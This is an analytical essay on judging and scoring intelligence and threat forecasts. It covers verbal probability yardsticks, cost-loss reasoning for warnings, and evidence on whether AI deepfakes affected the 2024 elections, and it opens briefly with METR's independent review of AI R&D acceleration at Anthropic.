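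The public can't see most of the evidence behind that opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The reviewers added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have read it differently.

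Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and that it isn't truly independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. None of this shows that its reviews are wrong, and they weren't flattering to Anthropic. But readers have to partly trust the reviewers to be fair, which is less of a problem with a public score that anyone can recalculate.

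### Whether good reasoning means accurate judgements

High marks for reasoning are worth having only if the assessments that earn them also tend to be more accurate. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Burgman, Marcoci and Vercammen, identifies this link as one of three assumptions behind ICD 203. The other two are that reviewers can apply the standards consistently and that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning.

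All three are open to doubt. One of the nine standards concerns charts and other visual material, and another concerns relevance to the reader. An assessment could do well on both and still be wrong about everything. Mandel and Tetlock describe analysts who broke the rules of probability more often after training in a structured technique, which shows that an orderly procedure can make reasoning worse. Outsiders also struggle to check the ratings. Van Gelder (2019) criticised the scale ODNI uses to rate assessments and noted that the document describing it did not appear to be public.

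An agency could test whether better-reasoned assessments are more accurate. One group of reviewers would rate the reasoning in a few hundred old assessments without knowing what happened next, and another would score the forecasts against what happened. If the highly rated assessments turned out no more accurate than the rest, the ratings would be measuring presentation. The test would be hard to do well with famous events, because the reviewers would already know the outcomes. Those who want to judge reasoning instead of outcomes would also need outcome scores to show that their method works.

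### When a warning is worth giving

People who judge assessments by their usefulness start from the decision a reader has to make. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the loss it would prevent and p the probability of the attack. A reader who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. One who doesn't can expect to lose p × L on average. The precaution is worth taking if C is smaller than p × L, which means:

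p > C/L

Suppose repairing a weakness costs a hospital £1 million and an attack through it would cost £20 million. The repair breaks even when the chance of an attack is 1 in 20, so the threshold is 5 per cent. At 6 per cent, a hundred warnings would lead to £100 million of repairs and prevent £120 million of damage. The agency would be right to issue them even though 94 would be false alarms.

The simple formula assumes the precaution always works. If the repair stops only half of attacks, it prevents half the loss on average, and the threshold doubles to 10 per cent.

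False alarms can also make people stop listening. Before September 2001, American decision makers received so many warnings of possible terrorist attacks that the warnings lost some of their force. If D is the damage that each false alarm does to later warnings, the condition becomes:

p > (C + D)/(L + D)

If D is £1 million, the hospital's threshold rises from 5 per cent to 9.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real value of D, so an agency and its critics can agree on the probability of an attack and still disagree about whether to warn.

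Agencies also have a reason to warn too often, because a hospital that acts on a warning pays for the repairs itself, while the agency takes some of the blame for an attack it failed to mention. An agency's own view of whether its warning was useful is therefore a poor guide. Asking the readers is better, but it has a flaw that follows from Betts's argument. A correct warning is useless in practice if a minister ignores it, even though the analysts may have done nothing wrong.

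Advocates of scoring can fairly reply that the cost-loss argument concerns the decision to warn, and that the probability can still be scored. If the agency puts the chance of an attack at 6 per cent a hundred times and six attacks occur, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though 94 warnings were false alarms. If no attacks occur, the agency probably overstated the danger, and the hospitals may have wasted their money.

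Publishing the probability also helps readers whose thresholds differ. The NCSC writes for sole traders as well as large organisations. A trader who would have to pay £1,000 to prevent a £3,000 loss should do so only if the probability of an attack is above 33 per cent. If an attack on either the trader or the hospital is "unlikely", meaning 25 to 35 per cent, the hospital should pay for its repairs, but the trader can't tell whether to act because the range includes probabilities on both sides of 33 per cent. An agency that only decided whether to warn would have to choose one threshold for both.

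### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A useful warning can also worsen the score of the forecast behind it. Suppose an agency gives a successful attack on hospitals a 60 per cent chance, the hospitals make repairs in response, and the attack fails. The agency's Brier penalty is 0.36. If everyone had ignored the warning and the attack had succeeded, the penalty would have been 0.16.

However, anyone who raises a false alarm can claim that the warning prevented the harm. For example, governments and companies spent heavily on fixing the millennium bug before 1 January 2000. Little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. Some countries that had done much less also escaped serious trouble, which supports the sceptics, although those countries may have benefited from software that others had repaired.

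An agency that wants credit for prevention should therefore write down beforehand who it expects to act on the warning, how their actions will stop the attack, and which group it will compare them with. It could randomly split 400 similar hospitals into two equal groups and warn the second a month after the first. If attackers broke into four hospitals in the first group and 16 in the second during that month, the warning probably prevented about a dozen break-ins. If they broke into four in each group, it probably made little difference.

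Few officials would want to explain to the second group why they had to wait. Officials could instead compare hospitals that made the repairs with those that did not, but hospitals that act promptly on warnings are probably better protected in other ways, so the comparison would make the agency look more effective than it is.

Sometimes the agency can avoid the problem by forecasting attempts instead of successes, since people still try to break into patched computers, which often log the attempts. The NCSC's forecast of ransomware attacks with AI-powered malware by 2028 could work this way if the agency said that failed attacks count.

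## The case that AI threats were exaggerated, and the 2024 elections

A forecast that attackers will use AI is easy to get right if failed attempts count, because somebody nearly always tries a new tool. Sceptics about AI threats think the right measure is how much harm AI added, compared with what would have happened without it.

People who argue that AI threats were exaggerated mainly cite the 2024 elections. Nearly half the world's population could vote in a national election in 2023 or 2024, soon after ChatGPT brought generative AI to the public in November 2022. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argued that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on the results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, had already reached a similar conclusion in *We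 Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people, made with AI.

### Why more fakes might not do more harm

Generative AI lowers the cost of making fakes, but not the cost of getting them in front of voters. Someone with a thousand followers can use it to make a hundred fakes a day, but still has only a thousand followers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore predicted before the 2024 elections that AI would make little difference.

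According to Simon and Altay, a flood of AI fakes would do damage only if AI helped liars more than honest publishers, voters saw the fakes, and the fakes persuaded them. They consider getting voters to see the fakes the main obstacle, because campaigns and entertainment already compete for voters' limited attention. The people who do see false stories have mostly gone looking for them, tend to agree with them already, and had plenty to choose from before AI.

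Persuading voters is also hard. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

Conversation with a chatbot may persuade people better than advertising does. Simon and Altay acknowledge experiments in which talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories or their worries about vaccines. But the experimenters paid people to take part, and a propagandist would need some other way to start millions of conversations. In a 2024 survey they cite, only 7 per cent of people used generative AI for political news. If that figure rises a lot, this part of their argument will be weaker for later elections.

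Kapoor and Narayanan also describe a history of false alarms. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly because it feared misinformation, and journalists reported similar fears when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023. As early as 1912, American legislators considered a bill against editing photographs of people without their consent. This history is only a weak reason to doubt the next warning, because the tools keep improving.

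### What people predicted for 2024

The official American forecasts were fairly cautious. In September 2023, DHS analysts wrote that Russia, China and Iran were "likely to use AI technologies" to improve and expand their influence operations against Americans. They did not say that this would change any election result.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, went further in January 2024. It warned in *The Global Risks Report 2024* that over the next two years false information, and tools for spreading it, "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments", and that synthetic content "will manipulate individuals, damage economies and fracture societies".

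The Forum also ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years, and this ranking attracted the most attention. It came from a survey of 1,490 experts in the autumn of 2023, who rated how much damage each risk would do, not how likely it was. The category included false information that people produced without AI. Asked separately which risks were most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, 53 per cent of the experts included AI-generated misinformation and disinformation. Each expert could choose up to five risks, so the figure is not their estimate of the chance of a crisis.

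On 15 May, as the November election approached, the US Director of National Intelligence told senators that new technologies, particularly generative AI, were "increasing the threat" by making influence operations cheaper and harder to trace (Haines, 2024, *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*). Two days later, DHS analysts wrote that AI tools "likely provide" attackers with "enhanced opportunities for interference", according to ABC News. The DHS statement is hard to score because an opportunity can exist even if nobody takes it.

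In July, an intelligence official called AI "a malign influence accelerant", The Washington Times (2024) reported. But ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) didn't mention AI. On 23 September, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) said that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign operations but had not so far revolutionised them. The analysts thought the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get round restrictions on AI tools undetected, build sophisticated models of their own, and target and spread the content effectively. An official told reporters that foreign actors were "behind in each of these three areas", according to The Washington Times (2024).

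ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) predicted more foreign social media posts before the vote, some of them "likely to be AI-generated or -enhanced". It also said that foreign actors "almost certainly" couldn't manipulate election processes enough to affect the presidential result without detection. That judgement was about interference with the running of the election, so it doesn't show what the agencies thought about fakes changing voters' minds.

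Commentators were much more alarmed. Simon and Altay quote a 2023 warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". CNBC reported that concern about AI "disrupting outcomes" had topped the World Economic Forum's list, although the top category covered false information of every kind. The Forum also exaggerated its own findings. An article on its website (World Economic Forum, 2024) said that false information "will present one of the biggest ever challenges" to democracy, while the report had said only that it "may" undermine new governments. Scoring the article or the headlines would therefore test a different forecast from the one in the report.

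### What the counts found

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They classified a case as deceptive if someone tried to make people believe something false, for example by faking a candidate's words. Half of the cases, 39, were not deceptive. In one, a candidate with laryngitis openly used an AI copy of his voice to talk to voters. In another, Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

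For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what it would have cost to hire a photo editor, video editor or voice actor to make something similar. No estimate was more than a few hundred dollars. They also found that *WIRED* had wrongly listed a video with a paid actor as AI-generated.

In the most famous American case, voters in New Hampshire received a call in January 2024 in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero 2024), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A voice impersonator might have charged a few hundred dollars. Even at $300 each, all 39 deceptive fakes would have cost less than $12,000. Campaigners spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, so the cost of making fakes was not what limited propagandists.

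These estimates have limits. Kapoor and Narayanan had already predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so it would be better if someone with no prediction to defend repeated the classification. They also estimated the cost of each fake separately. A few hundred dollars is a small sum for one video, but ten thousand personalised videos at that price would cost millions. They left out non-consensual sexual images, which they regard as a real but separate danger of AI.

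That omission matters for judging how much harm AI added. International IDEA's *AI and Information Integrity* (2025) reported that people in Brazil and Mexico had disproportionately targeted female and LGBTQIA+ candidates with demeaning and non-consensual content. A skilled photo editor could have made such images before AI, but a fee of a few hundred dollars might well deter someone who wanted to humiliate a local candidate. A foreign government would never notice that cost, so removing it may greatly increase harassment while adding almost nothing to state propaganda.

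A larger count came from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. Its researchers searched worldwide news coverage for political uses of generative AI in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents in 80 per cent of those countries. Foreign actors produced 20 per cent of the incidents, candidates or parties produced 25 per cent, and 46 per cent had no known source.

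The IPIE researchers classed 69 per cent of the incidents as harmful. This is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that half were not deceptive, because IPIE recorded how people had described each incident's role in the election, while Kapoor and Narayanan judged what its maker was trying to do. Neither measured how many votes the incidents changed. IPIE (2025) acknowledged in its press release that the effect of any technology on a particular election is hard to measure.

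Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. According to Tuquero, Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated. Russian operatives used AI too, but one of their best-known videos showed an actress falsely claiming that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run.

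### Three readings of the warning

Whether the warnings about 2024 were right depends on what they meant:

| Reading | Evidence from 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI fakes will appear | Russia and Iran both used AI to influence Americans, and IPIE found incidents in 80 per cent of countries | True |
| AI fakes will be widespread | Many countries, but few known cases and far more cheap fakes | Depends on the measure |
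| AI fakes will change results | No clear case in the main reviews | Not supported |

The first reading is close to what DHS forecast, and it came true. By September 2024, ODNI had seen Russia use AI to generate election text, images, audio and video. According to Dawn's *Concern over use of AI to influence US election* (2024), DHS said in its next annual assessment that Russian actors had used AI to create fake American news sites. However, the forecast was easy, because the analysts were predicting that something would continue. The original DHS document describes a deepfake of the American president that a Russian state broadcaster had shared in June 2023.

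The second reading can't be scored without a threshold. IPIE's press release called the use of AI "widespread" because it occurred in four fifths of the countries. The civil society alliance CIVICUS described the same data as "just 215 instances", far fewer than people had expected. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* also described all 215 as disinformation, although IPIE had included harmless uses. The average of about four incidents per country is a lot if the forecast was about how many countries would be affected, but very few if it was about how many fakes a typical voter would see.

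On the third reading, Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no country where AI misinformation had done as much as people had feared, and Simon and Altay concluded that politicians' own lies and other familiar influences mattered much more. The case Haines described to senators was from Slovakia, where a fake recording of a candidate discussing how to rig the vote appeared two days before the election. The candidate narrowly lost. Haines did not say the recording caused the defeat, and the election was in September 2023, so it can't count towards a forecast for 2024.

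Romania is harder to score. Its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after the intelligence services described a covert campaign on TikTok. The court mentioned improper use of AI in its reasons, but the main allegations concerned coordinated accounts and undeclared spending. An adjudicator would have to decide whether AI had to be the main cause or could be just one of the tools.

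The score depends heavily on the choice of reading. A forecaster who gave the first reading a 90 per cent chance would have a Brier score of 0.01, while one who gave the third the same chance would have 0.81 if an adjudicator ruled that it had not happened. The American agencies' forecasts were close to the first reading, and the sceptics were mostly attacking commentators who believed the third. Marking the agencies down for the commentators' mistake would be unfair, but they also deserve little credit for predicting something so safe.

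### What the counts may have missed

Defenders of the warnings reply that the public databases are incomplete. Their compilers depend on what journalists and fact-checkers notice. The editors of one election tracker told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that they would add entries "as we come across them". They would probably miss a fake that circulates only in private WhatsApp groups, which the Forum had named as a likely channel. CIVICUS also complains that Meta was the only large platform to publish figures on how much AI disinformation it found, and that it gave little detail.

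People send cheap fakes privately too, so missing cases would not necessarily change their comparison with AI fakes. But the most convincing AI fakes are the least likely to end up in a database of AI fakes, and AI-written text is especially hard to recognise, so the true ratio in the American election may be lower than seven to one. The gaps in the databases are a reason to doubt the counts, but a weaker reason to believe that hidden fakes changed a result, because a fake that changes many votes has to reach many people, and some of them would probably report it.

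Effects on trust are harder to rule out. Once people know about deepfakes, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. In 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that an image of a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. This tactic doesn't require a fake to exist, so a count of fakes would miss it. Surveys could show that trust fell, but it would be hard to attribute the fall to deepfakes, because people distrust politicians and the media for many other reasons and there is no comparable electorate that has never heard of deepfakes.

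Precautions may also have reduced the harm. American regulators banned AI voices in automated calls within days of the New Hampshire incident, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who helps run a database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that such measures "all mattered". But most of the deepfakes in that database were satire, so many of the refused requests may have been for jokes.

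Like other claims that a warning prevented what it predicted, this one needs to be tested against places that took fewer precautions. Sceptics can also reply that if the restrictions worked by leading Russian operatives to hire an actress instead of using AI, voters still saw a false video. This suggests that AI would have added little even without the restrictions.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

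Researchers know less about the 2025 elections. CIVICUS found no comprehensive data on them, partly because journalists had lost interest in the subject. It cites a review by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research institute, which concluded that AI was still adding to existing influence operations and was not disrupting elections on its own. Much of the newer research re-examines 2024. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combined data from two public trackers and sorted the uses of AI into types that included informing, campaigning and defaming. It gives a fuller picture of what people did with AI but, like the trackers, omits uses that never came to public attention.

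Before the American midterms of November 2026, campaigners were using deepfakes more openly. The American Prospect reported in April that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had released a video in which a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, read out his old social media posts. The video had a small label in the corner marking it as AI-generated. The magazine also reported that people had dismissed as fake genuine footage of Alex Pretti, who later had a fatal encounter with immigration officers in Minneapolis. More than two dozen states had laws on election deepfakes by then, but most of those laws only required campaigners to disclose them.

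The Talarico video shows why the added-harm test is still useful now that AI fakes are better. The video used words he had written but misleadingly presented them as something he had recorded. The committee could instead have put the same posts on screen or hired an actor to read them. To measure what AI added, a researcher would have to show the different versions to similar groups of voters and compare their reactions. The Prospect's article appeared months before the vote, so it can't show whether the video affected the result.

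Even if researchers find that deepfakes did serious damage in 2026, the forecasts for 2024 will be no more accurate, because a forecast that something will happen by a certain date is wrong if it happens later. The Forum's two-year forecast period ended in January 2026, so damage to elections in 2025 would count in its favor, but damage to the midterms would not. The Munich Security Conference did forecast later damage, writing that "peak AI" in elections was "yet to come", but it gave no date, so its forecast can never be proven wrong.

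The same rule applies to the sceptics. They were largely right about 2024, and Simon, Altay and another colleague had published the argument in 2023, before the elections. But Simon and Altay also think the evidence should make people sceptical of claims that AI will upend elections "in the years to come", and Kapoor and Narayanan do not believe that better technology will eventually make AI disinformation effective. Those are new forecasts about more capable systems, and they too have no deadline or stated probability.

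## Whether words such as "likely" can be scored

Most official forecasts express probability in words, which a checker has to turn into numbers before scoring the forecasts. Critics doubt that anyone can do this fairly, and some of the best evidence for their view comes from the CIA.

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds the analysts had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, as he recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability*. Their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent.

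No attack came in 1951, so the colleague who meant 20 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.04 and the one who meant 80 per cent would have 0.64 for the same sentence.

The phrase also made it hard to see whether the analysts later changed their minds. In a follow-up estimate that spring, *NIE 29/1* (1951), they wrote that new military preparations gave "added emphasis" to the earlier finding of a "serious possibility". Their estimate of the odds might have risen from 20 to 30 per cent, from 65 to 75 per cent, or not at all.

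Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such words fixed meanings. They started with eleven expressions, decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions, and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take about 12. "Chances about even" meant 50 per cent, "probably not" meant 30, and "almost certainly not" meant 7. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned modifiers in front of it.

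Kent called the colleagues who resisted "poets". They thought a writer could convey only a general idea of the odds, and one accused Kent of giving language a "bogus precision". Kent admitted they had one strong argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully defined meaning. Kent's own usage was not quite consistent. The essay lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the chart puts at 30 per cent, but a note beside the chart puts "unlikely" at about 25 per cent.

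Vague wording could have serious consequences. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

### The British and American yardsticks

Both governments now have official tables like Kent's. The British one comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and the American one from ODNI's ICD 203:

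| British term | Range | American term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
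| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British guidance dates from 24 March 2025, so it was in force when the NCSC published its second AI assessment that May. The January 2024 assessment predates the guidance but used the same body's yardstick, and British defence intelligence had published essentially the same bands in early 2023. The American directive dates from January 2015 and has had only technical amendments since, so it covers the intelligence agencies' 2024 election updates and their later threat assessments.

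But American analysts may not have followed the framework. In an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used it. If that is typical, a checker can't be sure that "likely" in an American assessment means 55 to 80 per cent.

The same word can also cover different probabilities in the two countries. An American analyst who gives an event a 40 per cent chance should call it "unlikely", but a British analyst should call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds more alarming.

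The British bands have gaps between them that add up to about 30 percentage points. An analyst who thinks an event has a 52 per cent chance must round down to "realistic possibility" or up to "likely", so two analysts who agree on 52 per cent could choose different words. If the event happened and a checker used the middle of each band, "realistic possibility" would score 0.30 and "likely" 0.12. The American bands have no gaps, but they share their edges, so 20 per cent counts as both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

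"Realistic possibility" is probably the most misleading British term. Many people would call a 10 per cent chance of a house fire a realistic possibility, but on the yardstick that is "highly unlikely". The phrase also breaks Kent's rule against putting adjectives in front of "possible". The NCSC seems to have expected confusion, because both of its AI assessments introduce the yardstick under the heading "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?"

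In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC also combined the phrase with a second hedge, saying there was a "realistic possibility" that expertise, money and good data "may become less important" to attackers over time. If "may" adds nothing, the forecast has a probability of about 45 per cent. If it does, the forecast gives only the probability that the change is possible, and nobody can score that. Kent had warned about this too. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75 per cent, a reader who took "we believe it likely" literally would multiply them and get 56 per cent.

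### What readers think the words mean

A yardstick can define what analysts mean by a word, but readers may still understand it differently. The CIA veteran Richards Heuer described an experiment in which 23 NATO officers accustomed to reading intelligence reports were given sentences that differed only in the probability phrase and wrote down a percentage for each. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about the other phrases.

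In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested whether a table of the official ranges helps readers by asking 924 people online to interpret statements containing the American terms. When participants saw only the words, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32 per cent of the time on average. Letting people click to open the table or hover over a word to see its range helped little. Matches rose to 66 per cent only when the range appeared in brackets in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

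This is awkward for the NCSC, which prints its yardstick once near the start of each assessment and then uses the words alone. Readers who don't look back at it may understand the words little better than people who never saw it. The British government says it chose its terms and ranges to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, which should help. Other researchers have built tables from how people already use such words, and found that these tables communicated climate risks better than the official table of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

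Even with the brackets, a third of interpretations missed the intended range, so the poets were partly right. But these experiments measured how well people communicate probabilities. To score the analysts' forecasts, a checker can use the analysts' own table, regardless of how the public understood the words.

### Three ways to turn a word into a number

The simplest way to turn a word into a number is to use the middle of its probability band, so that "unlikely" on the British yardstick becomes 30 per cent. This is the best single guess if the analyst's real estimate could equally well be anywhere in the band, but a worse one if analysts tend to use the word for probabilities near one end.

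A more cautious checker can score both ends of the band and report the range. Here are the Brier scores for one British "unlikely":

| Number used | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 30% | 0.4900 | 0.0900 |
| 35% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 |

The choice of number affects the score, but much less than whether the event happens. The wider American band leaves more doubt about the score, since "unlikely" could score from 0.30 to 0.64 if the event happens and from 0.04 to 0.20 if it doesn't.

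The choice of number matters even less when a checker scores many judgements together. Suppose analysts call ten events "unlikely" and three of them happen. The average score is 0.2100 if the checker uses 30 per cent throughout, and 0.2125 with either 25 or 35. But the analysts may have meant a different number each time. Their true score would be 0.17 if they had meant 35 per cent for the three events that happened and 25 for the others, and 0.25 if they had meant the reverse. A checker who wants to be sure of including the true score has to report this wider range.

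Paul Lehner and colleagues proposed another method in 2012 and tried it on fourteen documents about political developments. Readers study each forecast, and can take account of the surrounding text, to infer what probability its author would have given. The checker scores these numbers in the usual way. The method works even when the author used no official term, so it suits newspaper columns and company reports.

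However, the readers' own opinions can affect their answers. Someone who thinks fully automated attacks are inevitable may infer a higher number from "unlikely" than a sceptic would. Readers who know the outcome may also unintentionally infer a number that makes the author look right or wrong, so the checker should recruit people who don't know the outcome, or get their answers before the deadline.

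The methods can give quite different results. If readers took a British "unlikely" to mean 15 per cent and the event happened, the inferred score would be 0.72, compared with 0.49 using the middle of the band. The higher figure would fairly measure how badly the document misled its readers, but would exaggerate the analysts' mistake.

### How much accuracy the bands lose

Even if everyone understood the yardstick perfectly, the word "likely" would still not distinguish a 58 per cent chance from a 74 per cent one. To measure how much this matters, Friedman and colleagues took the percentages that forecasters had given on 380 questions in the American tournament, replaced each with the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores.

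Using the ICD 203 bands made scores only 0.7 per cent worse on average, a difference of about 0.001 on an average score of 0.153. Scores got 6.1 per cent worse for the superforecasters, whose finer distinctions contained more information. Using three bands, like the confidence ratings "low", "moderate" and "high", made everyone's scores 11.8 per cent worse on average. Using two bands, which is roughly what an analyst does by writing "we judge" or leaving it out, made them 31.4 per cent worse.

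This supports giving numbers, but it is also good evidence that a scale with seven bands loses little accuracy, at least for ordinary forecasters. It gives less support to the former analyst in The Cipher Brief who wants to cut the American scale to four bands and expects analysts to find them easier to use and more accurate. On the average question in the tournament, rounding to fewer than about six bands measurably reduced accuracy.

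The study is a limited guide to AI assessments. Its forecasts were made an average of 76 days before each question closed, whereas the NCSC's assessments look about two years ahead, and fine distinctions may be worth less over that longer period. The researchers also assumed that readers would understand every word as intended. Judging by Wintle's experiment, real readers lose much more through misunderstanding than through rounding.

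### Vagueness that a yardstick can't fix

Under ICD 203, analysts should be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of what they predict. A probability yardstick helps only with likelihood, and only if analysts use its terms.

In 2024, for example, the NCSC's analysts wrote that AI, if trained on good enough data, "has the potential" to generate malware that "could evade detection". Kent allowed "could" and "may" as synonyms for "possible", which gave no odds, and noted that analysts also used "could" to describe a capability. The British government now tells analysts to avoid sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making it clear. A checker who gives "could" a number is scoring a forecast that the analysts didn't make.

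Other statements have a clear probability but an unclear event. The analysts wrote in 2024 that AI was "almost certainly" making phishing and similar tricks "more effective", and in 2025 that it would do the same for parts of computer intrusion. As with uplift, they gave no measure of effectiveness, so one extra victim in a thousand would make the phishing claim correct. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly calls AI "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors", but adjudicators could reasonably disagree about which changes are fundamental.

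Deadlines can be vague as well. In 2024 the analysts expected criminals' use of AI to improve their operations to continue "to 2025 and beyond", and in 2025 they expected AI to cause problems "to 2027 and beyond". If "beyond" is part of the forecast, a checker can never mark it wrong. A checker could ignore the word and use the year, but should tell readers, because this makes the forecast stricter than the published one.

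Analysts sometimes omit the probability. In 2025, the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely", but its next sentence said that skilled hackers "will need to remain in the loop". Taken literally, the second statement rules out attacks that the first calls only unlikely. This is an old habit. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, searched the key judgements of American estimates from the 1950s onwards for 50 expressions and found that "will" was by far the most common, with more than 700 uses.

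### How probabilities disappear in public messages

The NCSC's forecast of a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on critical infrastructure by 2028 was soon repeated in public without its probability. *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) gives the original wording as "highly likely", which leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that no such attack happens.

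The agency's own press office left out the probability in the headline of its press release, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), and described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". News organisations differed in whether they included it. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presented the attacks as certain in its headline but used "will likely" in its first sentence. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) also had no probability in its headline. The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says* kept "highly likely" in its summary.

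Other news reports weakened the forecast. Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks by 2028, cyber chief warns* (2026) lowered it one probability band, to "likely", and the summary of Free Press Journal's *UK Warns Of AI-Powered Cyberattacks On Critical Infrastructure By 2028* said the UK "could face" attacks.

Someone scoring these versions, using the middle of the British band where there is one, would get very different results:

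| Wording | Number | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly likely" | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| "Likely" | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| "Will" | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| "Could" | None | None | None |

If no such attack happens by 2028, people who remember the word "will" may accuse the NCSC of a false alarm, even though its analysts allowed for that outcome. Most headlines also broadened the predicted event from an attack involving ransomware and AI-powered malware to any AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure. If hackers used AI to steal data from a power company, those headlines could come true without the original forecast being fulfilled.

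The NCSC's press office, like journalists, has strengthened these judgements. In the 2025 assessment, analysts wrote that "there is a risk" of AI developers putting a fast release ahead of security. The press office wrote that developers "will almost certainly prioritise" speed, turning a remark with no probability into a forecast of at least 95 per cent. In 2024, analysts wrote that novices' improved access to victims' systems would "likely contribute" to the ransomware threat. The NCSC titled its press release *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* (2024), and Computer Weekly titled its article *AI will heighten global ransomware threat, says NCSC*.

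A checker should also keep similar judgements separate. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive at a London defence institute, the agency thinks attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure. This forecast has the same deadline and targets as the ransomware forecast, but it is for a different event with a lower probability.

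### What would settle the dispute

An agency could test whether scoring its words is fair with fairly little work. Before choosing a word, each analyst would privately write down a percentage and file it with the judgement. After a few hundred judgements had reached their deadlines, a checker would score the private percentages and compare them with scores based on the middle of each word's band. If the two sets of scores were close, outsiders could trust the scores they calculate from published words. If analysts had written "likely" for anything from 40 to 90 per cent, as Kent's colleagues might have done, the critics would be right that scoring the words is unfair.

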